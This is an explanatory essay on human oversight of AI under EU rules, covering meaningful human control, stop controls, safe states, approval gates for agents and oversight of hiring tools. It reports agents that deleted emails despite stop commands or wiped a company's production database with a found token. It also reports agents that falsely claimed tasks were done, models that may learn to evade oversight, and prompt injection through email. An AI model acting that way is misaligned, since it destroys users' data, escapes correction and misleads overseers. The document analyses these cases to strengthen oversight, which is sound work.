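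The first arrangement fails safely when nobody is there, but a recruiter who clears 360 approvals in an hour spends only ten seconds on each. In the second arrangement, the same recruiter could spend the hour studying the 20 most doubtful cases for three minutes each, and might well prevent more wrongful rejections despite having less direct control over each decision.

Which decisions the recruiter approves also matters. Suppose the company changes the software so that, instead of rejecting applicants, it shows the recruiter the 40 highest-ranked. The recruiter must now approve each invitation to interview, and the company can truthfully say that a human decides whom to invite. But the other 360 applicants are excluded without anyone's approval.

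These arrangements all concern a system in use. Baum and Laux's scheme largely leaves out the directors' choice of whether to use a hiring system at all, which the 2019 experts placed under human-in-command.

### Why position isn't enough

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone on the loop who is systematically prepared, and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. This excludes a recruiter who has the right button but no training, as well as one who clicks "approve" 360 times without thinking.

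Baum and Laux compare two EU laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". As worded, its test is whether a human took part, and a perfunctory approval step can meet it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person in the loop who approves everything.

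Often the same employee approves individual decisions and monitors the system. For example, the recruiter who must approve each rejection may also be the person the company relies on to notice that the system is biased. Baum and Laux warn that overseeing a process while helping to run it creates conflicts of interest. They suggest that the software could flag where the recruiter's judgement departs from an independent benchmark, or that the company could give part of the oversight to someone else.

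*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to divide the work of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients and retrains the system if necessary, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The designer and the officer don't share the radiologist's interest in finishing the day's scans.

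A supervisor with the right position and plenty of training may still lack independence. Baum and Laux imagine a clinician who oversees a warning system in an intensive care unit and can override it at any time. After long exposure to the system, the clinician has learned to recognise danger largely as it does. The clinician can still disagree with a particular alert, but would have difficulty noticing a kind of danger that the system's way of measuring risk leaves out.

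### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats had faced the same problem earlier in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Critics feared that such weapons couldn't tell civilians from combatants, and that nobody would be responsible when they killed the wrong people. Some also held that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control life and death.

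The campaign group Article 36 put forward the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle specifies "meaningful" because militaries could already say that an operator was in the "kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this too loose because the operator often has little time and incomplete information, the way the system presents that information can bias the decision, and at worst the operator pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on.

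The European Group on Ethics brought the principle of meaningful human control into the EU's general discussion of AI with its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group saw a broad consensus, in the debates on weapons and self-driving vehicles, that such control is essential for moral responsibility. It held that nobody can shift that responsibility to a machine, and that people must be able to choose "whether, when and how" to delegate decisions. The 2019 definition of human-in-command is close to this last requirement. The group also asked whether humans might end up as moral "crumple zones", there only to absorb liability.

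The statement did not specify what makes control meaningful. Its rapporteur, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, had co-written an answer, published nine days earlier. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions for such control, which they adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

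The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on them. A system tracks something if its behaviour would change when that thing changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. To track wolves, it would have to answer "wolf" for a wolf on grass and "husky" for a husky in snow. It fails this test even if it labels every ordinary photograph correctly.

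The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when the crash happens, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink. With complex machines, the responsible person may be someone other than the operator. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them neglected their work, the responsibility may be theirs.

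A system can meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing condition, or the reverse. A hiring system might rank applicants on exactly the grounds that the employer and the law consider relevant, and change its rankings whenever those grounds change. If the firm that built it has closed and the recruiters who use it don't know what it can and can't do, the system tracks the right reasons, but its rankings can't be traced to anyone's understanding. A farmer who knows that the wolf classifier responds to snow, but connects it to an electric fence anyway and accepts responsibility for the result, meets the tracing condition with a system that fails the tracking condition.

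Neither condition for meaningful human control mentions the supervisor's position. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic engineering theories of control, which emphasise the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour fits people's reasons. A system could therefore be under meaningful human control without anyone monitoring it in real time, and requiring human approval for its actions would not guarantee such control.

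*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a case that shows how a gate can fail. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited AI system recommended the rejection. The system is biased against Black women, but its reasoning is opaque and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. Herbert makes the decision but can't explain why it was discriminatory, and Kozlovski concludes that Herbert has in effect become a messenger for the system. The company has put a person in the loop without securing either tracking or tracing.

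Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons can fail to settle a choice, which makes both tracking and tracing harder. Sometimes the relevant reasons favour neither option, yet the options aren't equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. An employer choosing between an experienced applicant and a promising beginner may be in the same position, and a system that follows the employer's reasons would then have no basis for choosing between them. Kozlovski leaves the solution to later work. The system could partly remedy the problem by passing such cases to a person, who can commit to one option and answer for it, but it would have to recognise that the reasons don't settle the choice.

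### A person in each decision, or effective correction?

Some participants in the weapons debate draw a stricter conclusion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Asaro and O'Connell, who insist that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to initiate each attack, and that preparation and planning can't replace that decision.

The main objection is that an operator may make the required decision without thinking, pressing a button by reflex. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to give the operator more time and better information, even if the army then carries out fewer attacks. They also don't need to show that the operator catches more errors than a machine would, because if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies, it is wrong however accurate the machine is.

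This reply is strong when the decision is whether to kill someone. It is much weaker for a welfare office, where claimants suffer if nothing happens. Slow human review there leaves claims undecided, and a family waiting for an allowance gains little from knowing that a human will eventually look at its file.

Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, whether or not a person takes part in every decision. The usual objection is that correcting a system that mostly works is hard to do well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation can leave people with more demanding work and less practice at it. An organisation may then have a supervisor who bears the responsibility but can't prevent the harm, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control.

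Baum and Laux propose designing the whole oversight arrangement around the task, with suitable staff, tools, time and authority, and spreading the work over several layers. The layers help because someone who reviews a month of results doesn't have to stay alert every minute. But an organisation still can't tell when it has done enough, because Baum and Laux require a "substantial" reduction in risk and concede that there is no ground truth for what counts as safe enough.

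### Limits set in advance

AI agents make both approaches harder to apply. If a person approves each step, the agent saves little work, and if a person reviews only the overall pattern, the harm may already have happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that people must do much of the oversight before the agent acts. An early version of this idea appeared in the weapons debate, where, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Roorda argued that armies could preserve meaningful human control by following NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing the means.

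Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But after a week, most of the people it has turned away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares a great deal about supervising students and would reject this pattern, but could not see it from any single refusal.

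The proposed remedy is a written "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, and the broader commitments it should respect, such as the research leader's duty to students. It also specifies when the agent must hand control back to a human, for instance when it is uncertain, a case is new or a pattern begins to drift. After each period of work, the research leader inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

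Tracking can be applied over a longer span. Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons close to an action, such as a clash in the diary, from more distant ones, such as a commitment to mentoring. An agent can respond perfectly to the close reasons and still miss the distant ones. A human assistant would pick up many of the distant reasons through training and conversation, but Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on an AI agent to do so, and that its user must therefore spell them out.

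Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee everything, and rely on revision and on the agent's duty to hand over difficult cases. To fulfil that duty, the agent must first recognise that a case is difficult. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and others, who found that language models do well on tidy ethical examples but struggle to pick out what matters morally in a noisy context.

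Another objection is that an agenda and inspection records may create only the appearance of control. Baum and colleagues answer only that their requirements make the pretence easier to identify. The agenda must state reasons, not just rules, people must be able to compare the agent's conduct with it, and revisions must change what the agent does. They also admit that the work will be too much for a user without support. They say that if current technology can't meet the requirements for a high-risk agent, the right response is to postpone its use.

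On this account, the user is answerable even for harm that nobody could have foreseen, in the sense that the user owes an explanation to those affected, such as a student who went without supervision. The user is to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The principal and the provider may each owe a full explanation for the same harm.

Baum and colleagues consider their approach compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, but they leave open whether any particular arrangement would satisfy it. They present limits set in advance as an addition to live intervention. The research leader could let the agent decline meetings on its own, since a student can be invited again the next day, but require approval before it sends an unpublished manuscript to anyone outside the group, since that disclosure cannot be undone.

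## Overriding and stopping a system while it runs

Limits set in advance won't cover everything, so people also need a way to step in while a system is running. Calls for one have appeared in European texts since 2017, at first as a kill switch. Article 14 of the AI Act turns this into a power to override outputs and bring the system to a safe halt.

### One intervention, step by step

An intervention succeeds only if something signals that the system is going wrong, a person notices and decides to act, the control works, and the system ends up in a safe state.

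In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, could not remotely stop an AI agent she had connected to her email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own computers, and she had told it to seek her approval before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent tried to delete emails without approval and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and ended its processes there.

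Yue could see what was happening to her inbox, but other failures are harder to notice. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the underlying system contradicted this. A supervisor who relies on such reports has no reason to step in. It is safer to monitor whatever the agent is supposed to change, such as a bank balance or the number of messages in an inbox.

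An operator has to notice a warning in time to override or stop the system. They may be watching other screens, or may have learned to dismiss an alarm that is nearly always false. People also tend to accept the output of a machine that usually works, which psychologists call automation bias.

Deciding to stop a system is hard because the disruption is immediate and obvious, while the harm prevented may never become visible. If a night-shift operator needs a manager's permission to halt a production line and the manager is asleep, the operator will probably wait for a second warning. An employer can help by writing down in advance what justifies a stop, and by not punishing operators for stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

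Yue's commands failed because they were only messages to the agent, which worked only if its language model acted on them. Ending the processes on the host computer did not depend on the model. Her instruction to seek approval had the same weakness as her commands. She believes the agent lost it during compaction, when the software condenses a long history to fit the amount of text the model can handle. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* adds that she first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did so well that she trusted it, and that she thinks the volume of her real inbox triggered the compaction. If she is right, nobody can rely on a safeguard tested only on a small, quiet system.

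Even a stop control that works can leave a task partly done. If someone stops an agent halfway through an order, it may already have charged the customer but not yet reserved the goods.

### From kill switches to regaining control

Under the European Parliament's 2017 licence for designers, designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". The licence covers only the control itself. The word "obvious" is useful because a new employee or a frightened bystander should be able to find the switch without the manual.

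The qualifier about design objectives gives designers wide discretion. The designer of a care robot that lifts patients out of bed could reasonably refuse to fit a switch that would make it drop the patient, but a designer could also use the qualifier to leave out a switch just because it is expensive. The licence doesn't specify who decides which omissions are acceptable, or what state the robot should be in after someone presses the switch.

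The 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI say, under the heading of technical robustness and safety, that AI systems should have safeguards that enable a fallback plan if problems arise. For example, a system might switch from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one, or ask for a human operator before continuing.

A bank whose lending model starts to go wrong could fall back on fixed rules about income and debt for simple applications and send the rest to staff. Applicants would still get answers, though more slowly. Having a fallback also makes people more willing to stop the system, because they lose less by stopping it. But the fallback needs upkeep, and it may not work if the bank's staff have not assessed a loan by hand for three years.

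The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have made both ideas binding for high-risk technologies. Article 8(1)(b) of the draft regulation required safeguards, including a fallback plan for safety and security risks. Article 7(1) required companies to develop, deploy and use these technologies in a way that guarantees "full human oversight at any time". Article 7(2) required that people be able to regain full control when needed, including by altering or halting the technology.

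The two paragraphs fit together if "oversight" means watching and "control" means directing. People would watch all the time but direct the machine only when necessary. This is more realistic than the European Parliament's 2017 position that humans should have control over intelligent machines at all times, because people can regain control only if they have first given some of it up. The reference to altering also improves on a plain kill switch. For example, a port operator who sees an automated crane misjudge distances in fog can slow it down, or restrict it to empty containers, without closing the port.

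Article 7(1) is still too broad. Its guarantee of full oversight "at any time" would seem to forbid automatic emergency braking, which leaves no time for a person to step in. The draft doesn't define "full" and makes no exception for cases where human involvement would increase the danger.

### Overriding an output and interrupting the system

The AI Act avoids this problem by qualifying the duty. Article 14(4) lists what supervisors of a high-risk system must be able to do "as appropriate and proportionate". In the text on the European Commission's page, point (d) concerns the use of the system in a particular situation, and point (e) concerns its operation.

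An AI system that recommends drug doses in a hospital can illustrate point (d). A doctor can decide not to use the system for a patient with a rare condition, or can disregard a recommendation after seeing it. But if the system sends its recommendation straight to an infusion pump, disregarding it doesn't change the dose. The doctor then needs an override, such as a way to enter a different dose before the pump starts. Point (d) also covers reversing the output, but correcting the record won't remove a drug that is already in the patient's bloodstream.

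Under point (e), the supervisor must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. If the dosing system makes three bad recommendations in a morning, the ward needs to be able to stop it, because overriding the recommendations one by one relies on a doctor spotting every bad one. Stopping the system over a single unusual patient, however, would needlessly deprive the rest of the ward of it.

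The override and stop controls a provider has to build depend on the risk. Nannini and colleagues read the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" to mean that the Act doesn't require human intervention before every decision. If the provider finds that the risk remaining after its other safeguards is acceptable without prior approval, nobody has to approve the action. This reading is sensible, but it leaves the assessment largely to the company that would have to pay for the controls. A provider that underestimates a risk is likely to build controls that are too weak.

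The duty also takes effect later for high-risk AI embedded in products, which can include medical devices. The rules apply to these systems only from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, eight months after they start to apply to stand-alone systems.

### When switching off does harm

Article 14 refers to a halt "in a safe state" because some machines are dangerous when they stop. A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain, without harming anyone, until somebody deals with the fault. For a factory saw, this is simply a stationary blade. For other systems, the designer has to find a safe condition and a safe way to reach it.

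A self-driving car at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres every second. If its software shuts down and the driver needs five seconds to take over, the car travels 167 metres with nobody in charge. If it brakes to a standstill in its lane instead, the lorry behind may hit it. The safe state is probably the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on, so the car must go on steering and watching the traffic for some time after someone has told it to stop. (The EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle-safety rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly, but the engineering problem is the same.)

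Stopping a patient monitor creates a different problem, because its alarms stop too. Suppose an AI system monitors the heart rhythms of 20 patients, and a nurse who is tired of false alarms turns it off. If a patient's heart then stops, no alarm will sound. A better stop procedure would switch the monitor to a conventional alarm with fixed limits and tell the nurses that the more sensitive system is off, so that they check on patients more often.

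Software needs a safe state too. If someone stops a program halfway through moving €500 from one account to another, the money may end up in neither. The program should therefore finish the transfer or roll it back before it halts. This makes the stop slower, which is acceptable when the delay is a fraction of a second, but not when the program is in the middle of a batch of 10,000 fraudulent transfers. A designer may therefore need to provide both an orderly stop and an immediate one.

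Some AI systems stop other equipment. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft treats systems that trigger safe-stop mechanisms as having a safety function. An AI system that detects malfunctions in a drug pump and halts it may therefore be high-risk. Its supervisors would then need a way to overrule it, for example when it keeps stopping a working pump and the patient needs the drug.

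### Two people for one identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system picks out people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

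Suppose a system at a stadium matches a visitor to a list of banned fans. Security staff may not turn the visitor away until two qualified people have each compared the images and confirmed the match, which makes both of them humans in the loop.

The benefit of a second person depends on how independently the two judge. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm the same false match only one time in a hundred. But their mistakes will be related if the visitor looks like the banned fan, or if the second person can see that the first has already clicked "confirm". The word "separately" should at least rule out a second signature that merely endorses the first.

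The rule protects people from false matches but does nothing about matches the system misses. It also has a large exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where the requirement for two people doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Nannini and colleagues overlook this exception when they call the obligation "absolute" for biometric identification.

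Police looking for an abducted child may have a good reason not to wait for a second opinion. But the exception covers the uses in which a false match can lead to arrest or deportation, whereas a false match at a stadium only causes a visitor to miss a football match. The main limit on the exception is that a legislature must have judged the requirement disproportionate, so a police force can't exempt itself because it is short of staff.

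### Approval before an agent acts

Stop buttons and overrides work best when there is some time between a system's output and its effect. With AI agents there is often very little, so by the time a supervisor reads the log at the end of the day, the agent's actions have already taken effect.

Nannini and colleagues divide oversight into reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while an action is under way, and continuously monitoring the system. They argue that review afterwards is not enough when an agent's action is irreversible, the irreversibility creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that risk is unacceptable even after other safeguards. Their examples of irreversible actions include sending emails to outsiders, making financial transactions, changing live databases and releasing code to live systems. In such cases, the provider needs prompts that ask a person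 to confirm high-impact actions, an undo function where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

Under this argument, only some irreversible actions need human approval. An email confirming a dentist's appointment is as irreversible as one telling a patient about a cancer diagnosis, but only the second clearly needs a human check. The same type of action can also need more oversight in some cases than in others. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a credit score close to the threshold for a loan, where a wrong decision is more likely than usual. They want software to determine how much oversight each action needs before the agent takes it, but they concede that no existing system does this adequately.

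They also argue that these controls must be outside the model. A model may fail to follow an instruction such as "do not delete files" because of an attack or for reasons nobody foresaw. Some models may have learned, from training data or rewards, to evade oversight. Withholding the ability is more reliable. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, even if it forgets an instruction or is attacked.

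If an agent stops completely each time an action needs approval, its owner will be tempted to require approval for fewer actions. Nannini and colleagues therefore propose pausing only the action awaiting approval and anything that depends on its result, while the agent continues with everything else.

An accounting agent might plan to pay a supplier €40,000, tell the supplier the money is on its way, file the minutes of a meeting, and check last month's travel expenses. If the payment needs approval, the agent holds both the payment and the message to the supplier, but it can file the minutes and check the expenses straight away. When the manager approves the payment three hours later, the software checks the held steps against current information before letting them proceed, in case the supplier has withdrawn the invoice.

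The difficulty is knowing which actions depend on each other. Two payments may share no data but draw on the same bank account, so if the agent makes the second while the first is on hold, there may not be enough money left for the first. The check before release might catch this, but only after the agent has made the second payment. The method probably works best for routine jobs whose dependencies someone has mapped, and less well for an agent that plans as it goes.

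In February 2026 guidance summarised by Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority adopted a simpler test, the "rule of 2", under which an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and autonomous action that affects people. An agent that reads incoming email, can open customer files and can send replies combines all three. A stranger could hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent reply with the files. If a person has to approve each reply, they have a chance to stop the files from being sent.

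### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The rule of 2 is mainly a defence against attackers, but an agent can do great damage with no attacker involved. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, came across a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It used an access token it had found, and nobody at PocketOS had realised that the token allowed this. The Verge advises some caution about the details because part of the account comes from the chatbot.

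The volume held the recent backups as well as the data, so one command destroyed both. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, Railway's interface did not prompt for confirmation, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. Rental businesses lost access to reservations they needed that weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed Railway's infrastructure as well as the agent.

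PocketOS could not reverse the deletion alone, but Railway eventually restored the data from off-site disaster backups. Until then, PocketOS staff rebuilt records from payment receipts and email logs, as Particle.news' *PocketOS Data Restored After AI Agent Wipe* describes. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours.

A stop button would not have helped, because nobody could have noticed the problem, decided to act and pressed the button within nine seconds. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss. A confirmation request might also have prevented it, if the request had gone to a person rather than the agent. Article 14 wouldn't normally have required either safeguard. Nannini and colleagues don't list coding agents among the high-risk categories, even though a coding agent can delete the records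 of a business in one of those categories.

Railway responded by introducing "soft deletes", which keep deleted data for 48 hours before removing it permanently. This protects customers only if someone notices the deletion and objects within that time.

### An invented example: a ten-minute veto

In this invented example, an AI agent at an insurance company pays small claims. Each payment is held for 10 minutes so that a supervisor can veto it. The supervisor checks the queue only every 15 minutes, so some payments go out before the supervisor sees them, even though the company tells its customers that a human can stop any payment.

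One payment in three goes out before the supervisor could have seen it. If the supervisor checks the queue at 9:00 and 9:15, a payment that enters at 9:02 goes out at 9:12, but one that enters at 9:07 is still waiting at 9:15. Every payment that arrives in the first 5 minutes after a check goes out unseen, and those 5 minutes are a third of the 15 minutes between checks.

If payments arrive evenly and each can be vetoed for w minutes, a supervisor who checks every T minutes will miss a share of 1 − w/T when w is shorter than T. If the supervisor checks at random moments, with an average gap of T minutes, the share missed is e^(−w/T).

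| When the supervisor looks | Share of payments that go out unseen |
|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | None |
| Every 15 minutes | 33% |
| Every 30 minutes | 67% |
| At random, every 15 minutes on average | 51% |

Random checks do worse than regular checks with the same average interval because more payments arrive during long gaps than during short ones. A supervisor who also answers the telephone is probably closer to the last row than to the second.

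These figures are based on a supervisor who can judge the whole queue at a glance. Suppose instead that one payment arrives 30 seconds past every minute and each takes 20 seconds to check. At 9:15, five of the last 15 payments have gone out and ten are waiting. A supervisor who starts with the oldest has just enough time to check all ten. If the screen shows the newest first, as most inboxes do, and the supervisor works in that order, three more go out before the supervisor has finished checking them, bringing the total to eight of 15.

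The company could lengthen the window to 20 minutes, which would inconvenience claimants very little. It could also have the software alert the supervisor to unusual payments or require approval for large ones, though requiring approval would make some claimants wait when the supervisor was away.

The same arithmetic applies to Railway's 48-hour window. A customer who checks its data once a day will find any deletion in time. But if nobody checks between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, a gap of 63 hours, data that an agent deletes on Friday night will be gone before anyone is back at work.

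## Supervision from design to withdrawal

A veto window or a stop button is useful only if somebody designs it well, gives it to a person who can use it, and later checks that it still suits the system. Human oversight therefore starts long before a system runs. Tools that rank job applicants are a good example, because the AI Act lists them as high-risk and several organisations share the work of supervising them.

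If a software company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on another company's language model and sells it to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a tool works. It extracts information from CVs and the job description, converts it into numbers, scores how well each applicant fits the job, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

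### Guidance for each stage

In *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*, from the EU-funded SHERPA project, Brey, Lundgren and colleagues match ethical requirements to the six phases of a standard process for data-mining projects. The phases are business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. They mark only five of the 26 items on their list as relevant in every phase, and human oversight is one of them. They mark redress as relevant only in deployment. They warn that the list gives rough guidance, since almost any value can matter in almost any phase.

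Their requirement 74 is more specific. In every phase, the team must identify who is in control and when, or with what tools, humans can intervene. It also calls for a human-in-the-loop without exception, although the EU's 2019 experts thought this was often impossible or undesirable. Requirement 73 covers the level of human control and safeguards against over-reliance.

*Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) adapts this work for EU research projects. The European Commission requested it, but it is neither official EU guidance nor mandatory for applicants. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the 2019 guidelines, also wrote a list of questions for companies to use in self-assessment, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group doesn't guarantee that a system assessed with the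 list meets the group's requirements.

Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the AI Act's technical requirements into 488 questions about hiring tools. They have not yet tested the questions in user studies. A small company may struggle to answer so many carefully.

For the supermarket's tool, the work might divide as follows:

| Stage | Who supervises | What they look at | What they can change | What record remains |
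|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The provider's managers, ideally with outside advice | What the ranking is for and whom it could harm | The aim, or whether to build the tool | Reasons for going ahead |
| Data | Data scientists and experienced recruiters | Whose CVs the provider uses and what counts as a good applicant | Sources, labels and test cases | The origin and version of each dataset |
| Model building | Developers and interface designers | Where a person can step in | Prompts, cut-offs, screens and controls | Design decisions and software versions |
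| Testing | Testers, compliance staff and trial recruiters | Errors, bias and whether recruiters understand the scores | The design, or the release date | Test results and compliance documents |
| Deployment | The employer's assigned supervisors | Whether the tool suits the vacancy | Where the employer uses it and who can overrule it | Instructions and training records |
| Monitoring | The employer locally, the provider across customers | Overrides, complaints and unusual patterns | Individual rankings, or the software | Logs and incident reports |
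| Modification | The provider | Whether the new version behaves differently | Whether to release, delay or undo the update | Both versions, the reason and who approved it |
| Withdrawal | The provider, the employer and public authorities | The fault and the unfinished cases | Whether the tool stays on sale or in use | Notices, final logs and technical documents |

### Purpose and data

Brey and colleagues want developers to test a system's business objective against the ethical requirements before building anything. The project continues if the objective is compatible and ends if it is inherently incompatible. If a change would resolve the conflict, the company makes that change. If compatibility is unclear, the company proceeds cautiously and keeps monitoring.

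At this stage, a company should abandon a tool for screening out likely trade union members. A tool that predicts who will stay for five years might penalise people who have taken parental leave, so the company could instead predict who can do the job. The option to proceed cautiously when an objective is unclear is a weak point, because a company under commercial pressure can call almost any doubtful objective unclear.

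Dainow and Brey write that the oversight requirement usually applies to a system's design, but that developers should check early how much oversight the objectives allow. If a software company promises every job applicant an answer within a minute, for example, recruiters can't check rejections before they go out. This is a good reason to settle the level of human control at the start. SHERPA's requirement 73 leaves out the business understanding phase, but requirement 49 is almost the same and covers every phase.

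Dainow and Brey tell developers to assume that the data they collect is biased, skewed or incomplete until someone proves otherwise. If the supermarket's managers have rarely hired people over 50, a tool trained on their decisions may learn to do the same. Experienced recruiters can help the data scientists because they know, for instance, that a string of short contracts may reflect seasonal work rather than unreliability.

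The provider has less control if it uses a ready-made language model without further training, as in the case Punzi and colleagues study. It can choose the test data but not the training data. If its tests reveal a bias, it can change the prompt, remove a detail from the CVs or switch to another model, but it can't correct the bias at its source.

Dainow and Brey also want developers to be able, whenever possible, to return the system to each of its past states and work out what it would have done then. This serves to explain a past result, unlike the rollback in the European Parliament's 2020 draft. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in January, the software company can run January's version on the same CV, unless the model's supplier has withdrawn that version.

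### Building and testing

Developers also decide what the tool's supervisors can see. The recruiter makes the final decision, but errors can arise much earlier. Suppose the software misreads a two-column CV and drops the applicant's ten years as a shop manager. The applicant then ranks 310th out of 400, and a recruiter who reads only the top 40 never learns of the mistake.

Punzi and colleagues therefore ask at which stages human oversight takes place, and whether supervisors can correct extraction errors or adjust the ranking by hand. To satisfy requirement 74, the developers could make the software refer any CV it can't read reliably to a person before scoring it. They would also need a screen that shows the original CV beside the extracted information.

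The way the tool presents scores matters too. If one applicant has 81 points and another has 79, a recruiter will probably prefer the first, even if the difference is noise. Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider tells the employer that the difference between two scores isn't statistically significant. The provider could show such scores as a tie.

Dainow and Brey want testers to treat a failure to meet the ethical requirements as seriously as a bug. They also recommend testing whether users understand the output, since users may interpret it differently from the developers. For example, recruiters might take a score of 70 to mean a 70% chance that the applicant will do the job well, when it only measures how closely the CV resembles the job description.

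Before the sale, the provider must check that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. Article 43 lets providers of hiring tools do this without an outside body, so everyone who supervises the tool before the sale may work for the company that wants to sell it. Dainow and Brey's general principle that independent third parties should be able to audit an AI system would reduce this problem, but only if someone carries out the audit.

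### From provider to deployer

Article 14(3) lets the provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover, among other things, the tool's accuracy and limitations, the oversight measures, any changes planned in advance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

Article 26 requires the supermarket to follow these instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). A recruiter who knows the tool well but needs a regional manager's permission to overrule it has little authority. The supermarket must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative (Bluenote Logic, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*).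 The provider can hardly be held responsible if the supermarket's website cuts off every CV after two pages.

Deployers that are public authorities must also not use a high-risk system that they find missing from the EU's database, and must tell the provider or distributor, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

This division of labour lets a provider pass the hardest work on to the deployer. It is easier to write "a senior recruiter must review every rejection" in the instructions than to design a tool that picks out the doubtful ones. Punzi and colleagues ask the provider to document whether the measures it leaves to the deployer are feasible. They may often be infeasible. HMRC, for example, lacked the staff for its payroll check.

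The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether supervisors have had specific training in how to exercise oversight, which is different from training in how to use the tool. A recruiter can learn to open a shortlist in ten minutes, but needs much longer to learn which kinds of CV the tool tends to get wrong and when to stop using it. The group also asks about measures against de-skilling.

In July 2026, European Union lawmakers relaxed a more general training duty. Providers and deployers of AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. The lawmakers argued that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. Article 26 sets a separate standard of competence for the people who supervise high-risk systems.

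### When the employer can't see inside

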